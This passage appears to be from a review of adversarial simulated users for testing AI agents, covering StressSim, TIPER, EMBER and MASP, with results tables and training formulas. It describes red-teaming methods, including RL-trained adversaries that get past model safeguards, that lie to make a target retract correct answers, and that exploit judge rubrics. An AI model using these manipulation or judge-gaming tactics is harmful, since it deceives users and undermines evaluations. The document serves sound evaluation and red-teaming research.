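On MultiWOZ, the customer who asks for unavailable services is harder than StressSim for all three targets on both measures. Sharma and colleagues respond that this customer preserves the goal less well. They point out that 80% and 84% of first attempts were valid with gpt-5.4-nano and kimi-k2.6. But with gemini-3.8-flash, 98% of first attempts were valid, and pass^4 still fell to 0.160, compared with 0.620 for StressSim. The scores also include only valid conversations, so a low share of valid first attempts makes a test more expensive but doesn't directly lower its score.

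A better defence of StressSim is that the two customers belong to different adversary classes. Shim and colleagues' simulator adds requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil. The StressSim instructions that Sharma and colleagues print limit the customer to information in her assigned goal, so this kind of search would be unlikely to produce such requests. The tester decides whether the extra requests are fair. If they are, StressSim's limits kept it from finding the most damaging customer in the comparison.

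Averaged over all nine rows, the customer who asks for unavailable services lowers pass^4 by 0.248 and the mean by 0.137, while StressSim lowers them by 0.223 and 0.116. Sharma and colleagues summarise their results by relative falls instead, which are larger for StressSim (69%) than for the customer (54%). But relative falls give a lot of weight to small numbers. A fall from 0.076 to 0 on retail tasks counts as 100%, more than a fall from 0.916 to 0.160 on MultiWOZ.

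The hand-written user's lead also comes almost entirely from MultiWOZ, where it is puzzlingly large. Asking for unavailable services lowered the average success rate by only about 7 points in Shim and colleagues' own MultiWOZ tests, compared with falls of 29 to 38 points in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The targets differ, and the small model that plays the customer may also act out this behaviour in an unusually damaging way.

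### Unequal budgets and tuning on the tested task

StressSim runs 20 search conversations per task before the final test, or 1,000 for each set of 50 tasks, while hand-written users require none. When Sharma and colleagues halved the number of search conversations for gemini-3.8-flash on retail tasks, the resulting adversary was less effective than the best hand-written user, with a pass^4 of 0.168 compared with 0.144. Doubling the number to 40 per task did not lower pass^4 below 0.100, but it lowered pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four attempts, from 0.668 to 0.568.

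StressSim also gets different instructions for every task, while each hand-written user stays the same across all 50 tasks. This gives StressSim the same advantage as the second kind of worst score defined earlier, which allows a different worst customer for each task. The instructions contain no names or order numbers, but they are clearly written for their task. Mei's instructions, for example, mention a broken chair and a switch from return to exchange.

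A closer comparison would also choose the hand-written user separately for each task. Running each of the four five times on a task takes 20 valid conversations, as many as StressSim's search. A tester could keep the most damaging user for that task, then score it on fresh conversations. Sharma and colleagues' table doesn't allow this calculation because it averages each user's results over all the tasks. Picking the best hand-written user in each row after seeing the scores already favors the hand-written users slightly, but picking one for each task could make them considerably stronger.

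The paper also doesn't test the three-part simulator with its original, unsearched instructions, so some of StressSim's effect could come from the planner and generator. The earlier transfer experiment, which used retail tasks, partly addresses this. With gpt-5.6-sol as the target, pass^4 was 0.296 with the standard user, 0.264 and 0.304 with the instructions found for the two smaller models, and 0.112 with the instructions found for gpt-5.6-sol. Those last instructions also lowered the mean from 0.480 to 0.332. The same three parts played the customer with every set of found instructions, so the search probably caused the drop for this target.

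The answer for gemini-3.8-flash is less clear. Instructions found for gpt-5.4-nano lowered its mean from 0.588 to 0.456, about two-thirds of the fall produced by instructions found for gemini-3.8-flash itself. This part of the effect could come from general difficulty or from the simulator's design. Sharma and colleagues argue from the transfer results that a fixed set of behaviours is unlikely to expose a given agent's weaknesses. However, they did not run the hand-written users against gpt-5.6-sol, so their argument rests on instructions fitted to other models.

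In another experiment, against kimi-k2.6 on MultiWOZ, Sharma and colleagues raised the penalty $\beta$ from 2 to 10, and pass^4 rose from 0.340 to 0.420. They interpret the rise as a trade-off between pressure and validity. But for any $\beta$ above 1, every valid conversation outscores every invalid one, and each candidate's score comes from a single conversation. As they describe the algorithm, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 10 therefore cannot reorder the candidates and can only change the numbers shown to the reflection model. Part of the 0.08 difference may be noise, which gives a hint of how much chance affects these scores.

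### What happens to invalid conversations

Sharma and colleagues discard invalid conversations and retry a task up to 15 times to collect five valid ones. This keeps a broken simulator from lowering the agent's score. It can also hide the agent's failures, because the agent's behavior partly determines whether the customer states all her facts.

Suppose a customer gives out her details slowly. She states everything in 60 of 100 conversations, and the agent succeeds in 30 of those. In the other 40, the agent wrongly tells her that nothing can be done, and she leaves before mentioning her last fact. The coverage rule marks those 40 as invalid, so the published success rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, although the agent succeeded in only 30 of all 100 conversations. This would distort the rate most for users with many invalid conversations. With gpt-5.4-nano on retail tasks, only 46% of first attempts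 were valid for the emotional user and 50% for the user who goes off on tangents, compared with 90% for StressSim.

To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 conversations using the same rules. Sharma and colleagues chose the conversations so that the judge had called about half of them valid and half invalid. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. On the final verdict, kappa was 0.679 between the judge and one annotator, 0.840 between the judge and the other, and 0.839 between the two annotators.

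The published precision and recall imply that the judge accepted 51 of the 100 conversations, and that one annotator would have rejected five of those and the other three. So between 6% and 10% of the accepted conversations were invalid by human standards. This error rate is modest, but Sharma and colleagues do not say whether the errors were mainly in conversations that the agent failed, where they would matter most.

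The judge was least reliable at deciding whether the customer had stated all the facts. It flagged 13 conversations for missing information, but one annotator agreed on only three of them and the other on eight. Sharma and colleagues call flagging too many conversations the safer error, because it makes them less likely to count an invalid conversation as a success for the adversary. This is true of the conversations that remain, but overly strict flagging also removes fair conversations, and if the agent failed many of those, its published score is too high.

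### How TIPER searches

TIPER aims for one persona that works across a whole domain. It divides the domain's tasks into three groups that do not overlap. For telecom there are 30 search tasks, 30 ranking tasks and 54 test tasks. The search starts from the benchmark's default user and runs for 15 generations, keeping up to three active personas. With the usual settings, a generation works as follows:

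1. The program picks a parent persona and runs it on ten search tasks, twice each.
2. GPT-5.5 reads conversations that the agent handled well and others that it failed. It suggests three ways to make the customer harder, picks one and rewrites roughly half the persona.
3. A smaller model rejects the new persona if it is unnatural, breaks the rules or refers to a specific task. A similarity check rejects near-copies of earlier attempts.
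4. The program runs the new persona on the same ten tasks. The agent must score strictly lower than it did with the parent.
5. A persona that passes goes on to the ranking tasks, again with two conversations each. Two judge models read the conversations that the agent failed. If more than 5% of those failures contain a serious error by the simulated user, the program rejects the persona.
6. The program compares the survivor with the active personas, task by task, and updates the active set.

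If a persona fails one of the checks, GPT-5.5 gets the reason and tries again, up to eight times per generation.

The 5% limit in the fifth step, called the integrity gate, is strict when the agent rarely fails. If the agent succeeds in 80% of 60 ranking conversations, there are 12 failures, so one flawed conversation is enough to reject the persona. Conversations that run out of time or steps don't count towards the score, so a persona gains nothing by stalling.

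The comparison in the last step uses Pareto dominance. Let $J_i(p)$ be the agent's score on ranking task $i$ with persona $p$. Persona $p$ dominates persona $q$ if

$$J_i(p) \le J_i(q)\ \text{for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad J_i(p) < J_i(q)\ \text{for at least one } i$$

Suppose the agent fails returns but not exchanges with a terse customer, fails exchanges but not returns with an indecisive customer, and handles both with a chatty customer. The terse and indecisive customers each dominate the chatty one, so the program drops the chatty persona. Neither of the remaining two dominates the other, so both stay available as parents. If more than three personas survive, the program keeps the three with the lowest average scores.

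When the search ends, the program selects the active persona with the lowest average on the ranking tasks. Xie and colleagues keep that persona unchanged and run three new conversations on each test task. Their two judges now read every conversation, and a conversation doesn't count if either judge finds a serious user error. Because only one persona is used in the test, it can miss failures that another persona would have exposed.

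One of the retail personas thinks of her requests as separate "tiny service tickets". She asks to change a laptop, and only later mentions that the same order should go to her New York address. She gives all the details and approves the agent's summary before the agent submits anything, but it then wrongly decides that it can make only one of the two changes. The same agent makes both changes for the default user, who mentions them earlier.

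### TIPER's results on held-out tasks

Xie and colleagues ran the method against GPT-5.4 in 12 domains from four benchmarks. τ³-bench covers customer service. In Lost-in-Conversation and ColBench, the agent has to solve a problem or write code with the user over several turns. VitaBench covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel bookings. The table gives average scores in percent and falls in percentage points.

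| Domain | Default user | TIPER | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5 | 56.2 | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
| Retail | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Airline | 86.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Maths | 89.9 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
| Database | 65.2 | 50.4 | 14.8 | 4.3 to 25.5 |
| Actions | 52.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
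| Coding | 44.6 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Delivery | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| In-store | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 to 20.8 |
| Travel | 51.7 | 34.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 to 28.3 |
| Cross-domain | 54.2 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 to 32.5 |

The score fell in all 12 domains, by a median of 16.1 points. If the personas had no effect and each result were a coin toss, all 12 scores would fall about once in 4,000 tries. But the intervals for banking, retail and airline include zero, so the data for those domains are also compatible with no effect.

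Xie and colleagues then repeated the whole search for six other agents in four of the domains. With GPT-5.4 included, there were 28 combinations of agent and domain, and the score fell in every one, by a median of 22.9 points. The interval includes zero in eight combinations. Five of those are in maths, where GLM-5.2, for example, lost only 0.8 points. In telecom, all seven agents lost at least 13 points, and none of the intervals includes zero.

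These results are stronger evidence than StressSim's that a search finds general weaknesses, because neither the search nor the choice of persona used the test tasks. But the test tasks came from the same domain as the search tasks, and a persona that makes agents fail new telecom tasks may not make them fail banking tasks.

### TIPER against the hand-written users

Xie and colleagues compared TIPER with Shim and colleagues' four behaviours in four domains, using GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as agents. The table shows how many percentage points the average score fell with the most damaging hand-written user and with TIPER.

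| Domain | Agent | Most damaging hand-written user | Its fall | TIPER's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | GPT-5.4 | Tangents | 14.2 | 25.3 |
| Telecom | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Tangents | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 | Impatience | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Airline | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Impatience | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 | Impatience | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Retail | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Incomplete utterances | 1.2 | 9.9 |
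| Delivery | GPT-5.4 | Impatience or unavailable services | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Delivery | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Incomplete utterances | 7.5 | 21.6 |

TIPER lowered the score most in all eight cases, with a median lead of 7.5 points over the strongest alternative. The alternatives included PPol, another persona search, which Xie and colleagues gave the same objective and search budget. Against the hand-written users alone, the median lead was about 7.8 points. That comparison favours the hand-written users in one respect, because the most damaging of them was chosen from the test results, while Xie and colleagues fixed TIPER's persona beforehand.

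The lead is large on delivery tasks but only 1 point for GPT-5.4 on airline tasks, which is too small to be meaningful with such wide intervals. The budgets are also unequal. TIPER's searches in the four VitaBench domains each took 430 to 530 conversations. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 12 main GPT-5.4 settings cost $1,500 to $2,500 to run, or roughly $125 to $210 per domain. They describe this as a comparison between different kinds of user, not a matched contest between algorithms.

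The customer who asks for unavailable services did little to lower scores in these tests. The score fell in three of the eight cases, stayed the same in one and rose in four, including a 10-point rise for DeepSeek V4 Flash on airline tasks. The same behaviour beat StressSim on MultiWOZ, so a hand-written user that works very well on one benchmark can be nearly useless on another. A tester who had chosen this user because of its MultiWOZ results would have missed most of the weaknesses that TIPER found in telecom and delivery agents.

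### Why a constraint can strengthen the search

In telecom, TIPER chose a less damaging persona when its integrity gate was removed, even though the gate prevents it from choosing some personas. Without the gate, the persona lowered GPT-5.4's score by 10.5 points instead of 25.3. Without the check on the persona's text, the score fell by only 4.3 points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the drop shrank from 13.0 points to 8.0 without the gate and 4.9 without the text check.

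During the search, a failure counts even if the customer broke the task, but Xie and colleagues remove such conversations from the final test. Suppose persona A makes the agent fail 40 conversations out of 100, all fairly. Persona B makes it fail 50, but in 35 of those the customer contradicted her own goal. A search without the gate would select B. Removing B's 35 broken conversations in the final test leaves 15 failures out of 65, a failure rate of 23%, compared with 40% for A. The gate rejects B early, so the search can continue from personas like A.

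The text check may help for another reason. A persona that mentions details of the search tasks could greatly reduce a model's performance on those tasks but have no effect on new ones. Xie and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test them separately.

Xie and colleagues also report no repeated searches, and two searches with the same settings could end with different personas. Some indirect evidence suggests that luck doesn't fully explain the results. When they changed the model that rewrites the personas, the telecom fall for GPT-5.4 stayed between 23.5 and 29.6 points, well above the 10.5 points without the gate. But the same change reduced the delivery result from 25.0 points to as little as 7.5, and they tested the gate only in telecom.

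### Checking the failures by hand

Xie and colleagues designed TIPER partly because they had found task-critical user errors in 28% of τ-Trait conversations, so they also had people check TIPER's results. They sampled 150 GPT-5.4 failures that had passed the automated checks, 30 each from telecom, banking, maths, coding and delivery. Two annotators judged each conversation without seeing the method, the score or the automated verdict, and they agreed on 145. After a third annotator settled the disagreements, 148 conversations were judged valid, one invalid and one uncertain. In 143 of the valid conversations, the annotators also identified a specific mistake by the agent.

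This is good evidence that the accepted failures are real. It does not show how many fair conversations the automated judges rejected, since the sample contains only accepted ones, or whether the persona caused the mistakes. GPT-5.4 fails 18.5% of telecom conversations with the default user and 43.8% with TIPER's persona, so roughly four in ten of the telecom failures would be expected without the persona. In banking, where it fails about two-thirds of conversations with the default user, the share is around nine in ten.

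The audit's results also depend on what the rules allow a user to leave out. In one coding task, the user wants a function that describes the weather, with exact thresholds for words such as "breezy". The agent asks about the temperature units, the thresholds and the style of the phrases, all in one message. The user replies that the units were not specified and that a simple phrase will do. The agent then invents its own thresholds, and its code fails the tests. Xie and colleagues count this as a fair failure, because the user would have given the thresholds if the agent had asked about them again. Someone who expects users to answer the questions they are asked might disagree, and would count fewer agent failures in the same conversations.

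### The same persona with another model playing the user

GPT-5.4 played the user in all the main TIPER experiments. To see how much this mattered, Xie and colleagues gave the personas they had found for the GPT-5.4 agent to two other simulator backbones, without searching again. They compared each backbone's result with the result from its own default user.

| Model playing the user | Fall in telecom | Fall in delivery |
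|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Every row used the same agent and persona text. In telecom, more than 80% of the effect disappeared when another model played the user. The delivery persona kept more of its effect, especially on consistency. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three trials fell by 20.0 and 17.5 points with the two new user models, compared with 22.5 points with the original one.

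The effect may be weaker because the models act out the same instructions differently. Xie and colleagues did not measure how closely each model followed the persona, so the new backbones may have played a milder customer, or the search may have found habits of GPT-5.4 that the persona text does not mention. In both cases, the telecom result comes from the combination of the persona and GPT-5.4. Confusion caused by GPT-5.4 facing its own style does not alone explain the result, since GPT-5.4 also played the user against the six other agents, and all of them lost at least 13 points in telecom.

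## Adversarial users trained by reinforcement learning

Automated search rewrites the simulated user's instructions but leaves the model that plays the user unchanged. The instructions it finds may work poorly with another model. When Xie and colleagues gave their telecom persona to a different model, most of its effect disappeared. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights of the model that writes the user's turns until those turns make the target fail more often.

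### The learning problem

Suppose the test objective is to make the target abandon a correct answer. The target has just said, correctly, that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, and the adversary has to write the user's next message.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is what the adversary can see, namely the test objective $o$ and the conversation so far, $h_t$. The action is the whole of the next user turn, $u_t$. The target's reply $y_t$ then extends the conversation and creates the next state:

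$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(u_t \mid o, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, u_t, y_t)$$

At the end, a rubric turns the target's replies into a reward, for example 1 if the target said it had been wrong and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward.

The adversary writes each turn one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each training update makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Huang and colleagues calculate the update only from the adversary's tokens, not the target's. Otherwise, a successful conversation would also teach the adversary to write like the assistant it is questioning. Their adversary already tended to go back to talking like an assistant after two turns in the user's role, so their main experiments stop at two turns.

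### An early adversary that bargained

Before today's chatbots existed, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against small neural networks that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each side's values for the items were private and added up to 10, and both sides scored 0 if they failed to agree. The adversary's reward was its own score minus the target's.

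Both targets learned by imitating human bargaining, and one then learned to improve its own score through reinforcement learning. The table shows each opponent's average lead over the targets.

| Opponent | Lead over the imitation agent | Lead over the RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL agent | 2.68 | 0.05 |
| Adversary trained by RL | 4.25 | 2.32 |
| Strongest attack using the target's weights | 5.83 | 5.78 |

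The trained adversary raised the lead over the RL agent from 0.05 to 2.32. The abstract reports that attacks moved the RL agent's average advantage from 2.68 to −5.76, but those figures don't measure the trained adversary's effect. The 2.68 is the RL agent's ordinary lead over the weaker imitation agent. The −5.76 roughly matches the strongest attack in the last row, which chose replacement words by inspecting the target's weights.

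The rules also helped the adversary, which automatically took whatever the target left, so every negotiation ended in agreement, compared with 76% when two ordinary RL agents played. That help doesn't explain its lead, because another attack, which reused sentences from successful negotiations, had the same help and still finished 1.19 points behind the RL agent. But some of the wins are unconvincing. In one, the adversary wrote "take book you get rest", which a person might also have misread. The target agreed, took only the book and scored 2, while the adversary got everything else and scored 9.

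### Comparing attempts within a group

A negotiation nearly always produces a score that is better or worse than the last one. Many tests of language models only record whether a failure occurred, and the adversary has to learn from that. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The adversary makes $G$ attempts from the same starting point, and the program compares each attempt's reward $r_k$ with the others:

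$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_k$ is the attempt's advantage. Suppose the adversary writes four objections to the Djokovic answer and only the first makes the target back down. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the first message more likely and those of the other three less likely.

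Every token in the first message gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. Over many groups, tokens that were there by chance appear in failures as often as in successes, so their credit tends to cancel out.

If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0 and so is every difference from it. All four advantages are then 0 (programs add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero), so the weights don't change and the four queries don't improve the adversary. The weights also stay the same if all four attempts succeed, because every difference from the mean is again 0.

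Larger groups help, but not much when successes are very rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of four contains at least one success about 4% of the time, and a group of 32, the size that Huang and colleagues use, about 28% of the time. A single success among 32 attempts has a large influence on training, with an advantage of 5.57 compared with −0.18 for each failure. But if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, more than 99% of groups of 32 contain no successes.

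### Rewards for rare behaviours

One remedy is to reward the adversary for coming close. In the backing-down test, Huang and colleagues base the reward on the log-probability that the target's next words are "I made a mistake" or a variant of it, whether or not the target actually writes the phrase. Suppose the probabilities after four different messages are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A yes-or-no rubric would almost certainly score all four messages zero. With log-probabilities as rewards, the advantages are −0.90, 0.30, −0.90 and 1.51, so training favors the second message and, more strongly, the fourth.

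This requires access to the target's token probabilities, which models with public weights provide. It also requires a phrase that marks the failure, and many failures have no such phrase. For example, a model could give a user bad medical advice in many different ways.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed a reward for behaviours that testers can only describe in ordinary language. Its propensity bound, or PRBO, is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit the description, according to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in a million replies and another once in 10,000. A judge that reads four replies to each will almost certainly score both prompts 0. If the bound is higher for the second prompt, training can reward the adversary for moving towards it. A low value is harder to interpret, because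 the behaviour may be rare or the bound may be loose.

Transluce trained adversaries with this reward against models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The adversaries found ordinary-looking prompts that drew previously unknown harmful replies. Each attempt used only one prompt, so the work does not show how well the bound guides a longer conversation. Much of the earlier work on such "investigator" models also used single prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigators to write prompts that induce a chosen behaviour, such as a hallucination. They designed the investigators to be reusable, so that the computation used for training serves many behaviours.

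A denser reward does not always solve the problem. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), a study of getting past safeguards, adversaries trained with the propensity bound had success rates near zero on four especially difficult behaviours. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded on one of the four.

An adversary trained on any reward can also learn to exploit the judge. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 1,300 unexpected behaviour patterns in six open models. They report that automated search often found gaps in their rubrics, especially for behaviours that were hard to produce. One early judge, for example, counted harmless advice as harmful. They had people review what the search found and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. They describe evolving prompts and testing them in bulk,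 and don't mention reinforcement learning. Some of the behaviours they found appear in only 1% of replies, so it is possible to find rare failures without training an adversary's weights.

Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with unfinished messages, which sometimes earned the adversary an undeserved reward. They made the adversary more likely to finish within its 128-token limit. For two of their three tasks, they also judged the final results with a larger model than the one that gave rewards during training. On their safeguards task, a cruder measure that only checked whether a reply contained a particular sentence gave success rates of 86% or more against every target. But the target sometimes quoted the sentence to condemn it, which this measure still counted as a success.

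### How EMBER trains a user over several turns

EMBER, which Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford published in December 2025, extends this training to conversations. It belongs to the online family of methods described earlier, in which the adversary sends its own messages and learns from the replies. To represent the offline family, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 140,000 logged conversations to predict the user's message from the target's reply. To represent the third family, which relies on prior knowledge alone, they used published test cases and a model given EMBER's prompt but no additional training.

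For one new turn, EMBER is ordinary GRPO. For $n$ turns, the adversary and the target alternate until the conversation ends, and the rubric scores the whole of it. With $l_{kj}$ tokens in turn $j$ of attempt $k$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{Gn}\sum_{k,\,j}\frac{1}{l_{kj}}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\phi_{kjt}A_k,\ \bar{\phi}_{kjt}A_k\bigr)\right]$$

The ratio $\phi_{kjt}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, so it starts at 1. The barred version, $\bar{\phi}_{kjt}$, is the same ratio clipped to lie between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which limits how far one batch of conversations can change the probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The innermost sum covers only the adversary's tokens. Every turn in an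 attempt shares the same advantage $A_k$, so a clumsy opening message gets full credit if the second message succeeds.

EMBER tries 32 versions of only the first new turn and continues each without branching again, which keeps the total at 32 conversations. If the adversary tried 32 versions of every turn, three turns would produce 32³, or 32,768, conversations.

In the simplest version of multi-turn training, the adversary collapsed into sending the same message every turn, and the target repeated itself in response. Huang and colleagues therefore penalized overlap in n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) between consecutive user turns.

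They also had the adversary write a short strategy before each message, such as "Pretend to be confused". This divides the choice in two:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,P(x \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the strategy and $x$ is the message. Changing a few words in a message usually produces a paraphrase, but changing the strategy produces a different kind of message, so the adversary explores more widely. In backing-down tests against Mistral 7B v0.3, a small open model, adversaries that received no information about the objective succeeded less than 10% of the time. Stating the objective raised the rate to about 40%, and adding the strategy step raised it to almost 80%. Giving the adversary examples of strategies did not help further. The main results for the same target are lower, at 58%, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

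### EMBER's results

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the adversary and ran it on three tasks. The first tests whether the target stands by a correct answer, using 73 conversations from a published benchmark. The second tests whether the target remembers a preference that the user mentioned earlier, using 20 conversations. The third tests whether the adversary can get past the target's safeguards. The table gives the adversary's success rates in percent, averaged over five targets with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

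| Method | Abandons a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test cases | 4.4 | 25.0 | Not tested |
| Untrained model with EMBER's prompt | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on logs | 10.4 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| EMBER, one turn | 41.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
| EMBER, two turns | 38.7 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

The abstract gives EMBER's average success on three tasks as 45%, 19% and 77% after a few thousand queries. These averages use the better of EMBER's one-turn and two-turn versions for each target. Choosing the version after seeing the results makes little difference here, since the one-turn version alone reaches 42% on the first task and 77% on the third.

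The abstract also says that published test cases find few failures or none, which is true of the first task with newer target models. The test cases made Mistral back down 20.6% of the time, but the rates for Llama 3.1 and the three Qwen3 models were between 0 and 1.4%. The benchmark had become too easy for newer models within a year of its release, while EMBER still made them back down between 21% and 52% of the time.

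The results differed on the second task, where published test cases made the three smaller targets forget a preference in 35% to 40% of conversations, compared with 20% to 25% for EMBER's two-turn version. EMBER did better only against the two largest targets, succeeding in 13% and 16% of conversations, compared with 5% for the published cases. These comparisons are rough because, with 20 conversations, one extra failure adds 5 points. Even so, the published questions, which were written in advance, caused more failures on average than the trained adversary, so discarding them as outdated would have meant losing the more effective test.

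In the second task, for example, a user says that they dislike brown in any shade, and the adversary later asks for colours for the kitchen cabinets. Qwen3-8B suggests soft beige. The adversary's question is ordinary, and some people would not call beige a shade of brown. In a hand-labelled sample of 201 replies, 94% of the failures that the judge reported were real, and the judge missed 17% of the real failures.

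In the first task, the adversary is much less pleasant. It first claimed that three sources contradicted the Djokovic answer, but Qwen3-8B did not change it. The adversary then falsely said that an official website named Alexander Zverev as the winner and that Qwen3-8B had already admitted being wrong. Qwen3-8B apologised and told the user that Zverev had won. A real user might be just as wrong and angry, but this adversary is free to lie, so its class is broader than the one in StressSim or TIPER, where the user has to stick to the facts of a task.

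Unlike TIPER, EMBER has no held-out tasks in the backing-down test, so its adversary was scored on the same 73 conversations it trained on. This is less worrying because, in a separate experiment, adversaries that trained on only one of the 73 still succeeded about 30% of the time on average against Mistral, so they had learned something that worked on other questions. But their success rate depended heavily on which conversation they trained on.

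Longer conversations did not reliably help the adversarial users. A second turn raised their success against all five targets in the preference task, but more than halved their average success in the safeguards task. In a further test, they got Mistral to back down less often as the number of turns rose from one to three. Huang and colleagues suggest that credit is harder to assign over several turns. They also think an untrained model starts out with direct approaches, so it rarely happens to try a plan that needs a patient first step. If so, the results are better evidence about current training methods than about whether long conversations are dangerous.

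The training was also somewhat specific to its target. Huang and colleagues tested adversaries trained against Mistral, Llama and Qwen on the other two models. The adversary trained against Llama transferred best, although it had the lowest success against its own target. The one trained against Mistral had the highest success against its own target and transferred worst. Three adversaries are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that an adversary's high success against one model is a poor guide to its success against another.

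### The prompted user that nobody measured

Huang and colleagues' framework includes a prompted model that reacts to the target's replies, as hand-written personas do, but they report no results for it. The closest result is for the untrained Qwen3-4B in the table, which used EMBER's prompt and made targets back down only 1.4% to 2.7% of the time.

That control is good evidence that the training matters, because the same model with the same instructions did much worse without it. Using a larger model made little difference. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 2.3% against three targets and Qwen3-8B averaged 3.2%. After training, Qwen3-4B reached 51.9% and Qwen3-8B reached 49.2%.

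But models of this size are weak at playing users. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to play their customers, and a model of that class with a carefully written persona might do far better than 2%. EMBER's results don't show how much of its lead would remain over such a model.

### MASP and the reasonable user

A user rewarded only when the system fails may learn to refuse everything. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with MASP, which trains a dialogue system and its user against each other. They mainly aim to improve the system at tasks such as persuading someone to donate to charity, but the method also produces an adversarial user.

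The user's reward depends on an estimate of its state of mind. A separate model reads the conversation and describes what the user believes, wants and intends, with scores for receptivity, confidence and mood. The program turns this description into a vector $z_t$. It then measures how far the user has moved from its starting state $z_0$ towards a goal state $z^\star$, which in the charity task is someone who trusts the charity and intends to donate now. Leaving out some weights and a small constant, progress is

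$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0)\cdot(z^\star - z_0)}{\lVert z^\star - z_0\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. In each turn, the user's reward is

$$r_t^{U} = -w_{\text{prog}}\,(s_{t+1} - s_t) + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t$$

The rationality score $q_t$ comes from a judge model. It is 1 if the response makes sense for someone in that state of mind, −1 if it doesn't and 0 if the program can't read the verdict.

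In the charity task, $w_{\text{prog}}$ is 1 and $w_{\text{rat}}$ is 0.5. Suppose the system gives a clear, honest answer to the user's worry about how the charity spends its money. If the user softens, moving 0.3 of the way to the goal, and the judge finds this rational, the reward is −0.3 + 0.5, or 0.2. If the user does not move toward the goal and the judge finds this irrational, the reward is −0.5, so softening is better. If the system had ignored the worry, a refusal would be rational and earn 0.5.

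Without the rationality term, the user would earn −0.3 for softening and 0 for refusing, however good the system's answer was. Liu and colleagues used this reward in three of their four tasks, where they set $w_{\text{rat}}$ to 0. In those tasks, only a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as limited the user's stubbornness.

That starting model learned to imitate the user's side of human conversations, and in most tasks it serves as the "soft" user. The "hard" user starts from the same model and then alternates with the system in rounds of adversarial training. The charity task with Qwen3-4B used 100 rounds of 80 conversations. Liu and colleagues then tested six systems with both users. They built three versions on each of two sizes of Qwen3: MASP's own system, one trained only by imitation, and one with a planner but no adversarial user.

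| Task | Systems that did worse with the adversarially trained user | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Charity persuasion | 6 of 6 | −8.1 to −4.0 |
| Empathy | 6 of 6 | −2.7 to −0.5 |
| Emotional support | 1 of 6 | −7.7 to +3.6 |
| Bargaining | 1 of 6 | −31.2 to +17.9 |

Adversarial training made the user consistently harder in only two of the four tasks. In emotional support, four of the six systems did slightly better with the hard user and one was unchanged. The test is lenient, since it counts a conversation as a success when the user feels somewhat better, even if the problem remains. But the hard user didn't lower the scores of the four systems that succeeded at least 95% of the time with the soft user, even though those scores had plenty of room to fall.

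In bargaining, the trained seller accepted deals that favoured the buyer more often than the imitation seller did, so Liu and colleagues swap the labels and call the imitation seller "hard". The trained seller may have been easier to bargain with because its reward measures the seller's state of mind and not the price. It could earn the reward by seeming reluctant and still sell cheaply. A tester who assumed the adversarially trained user was harder would have been wrong in half of these tasks.

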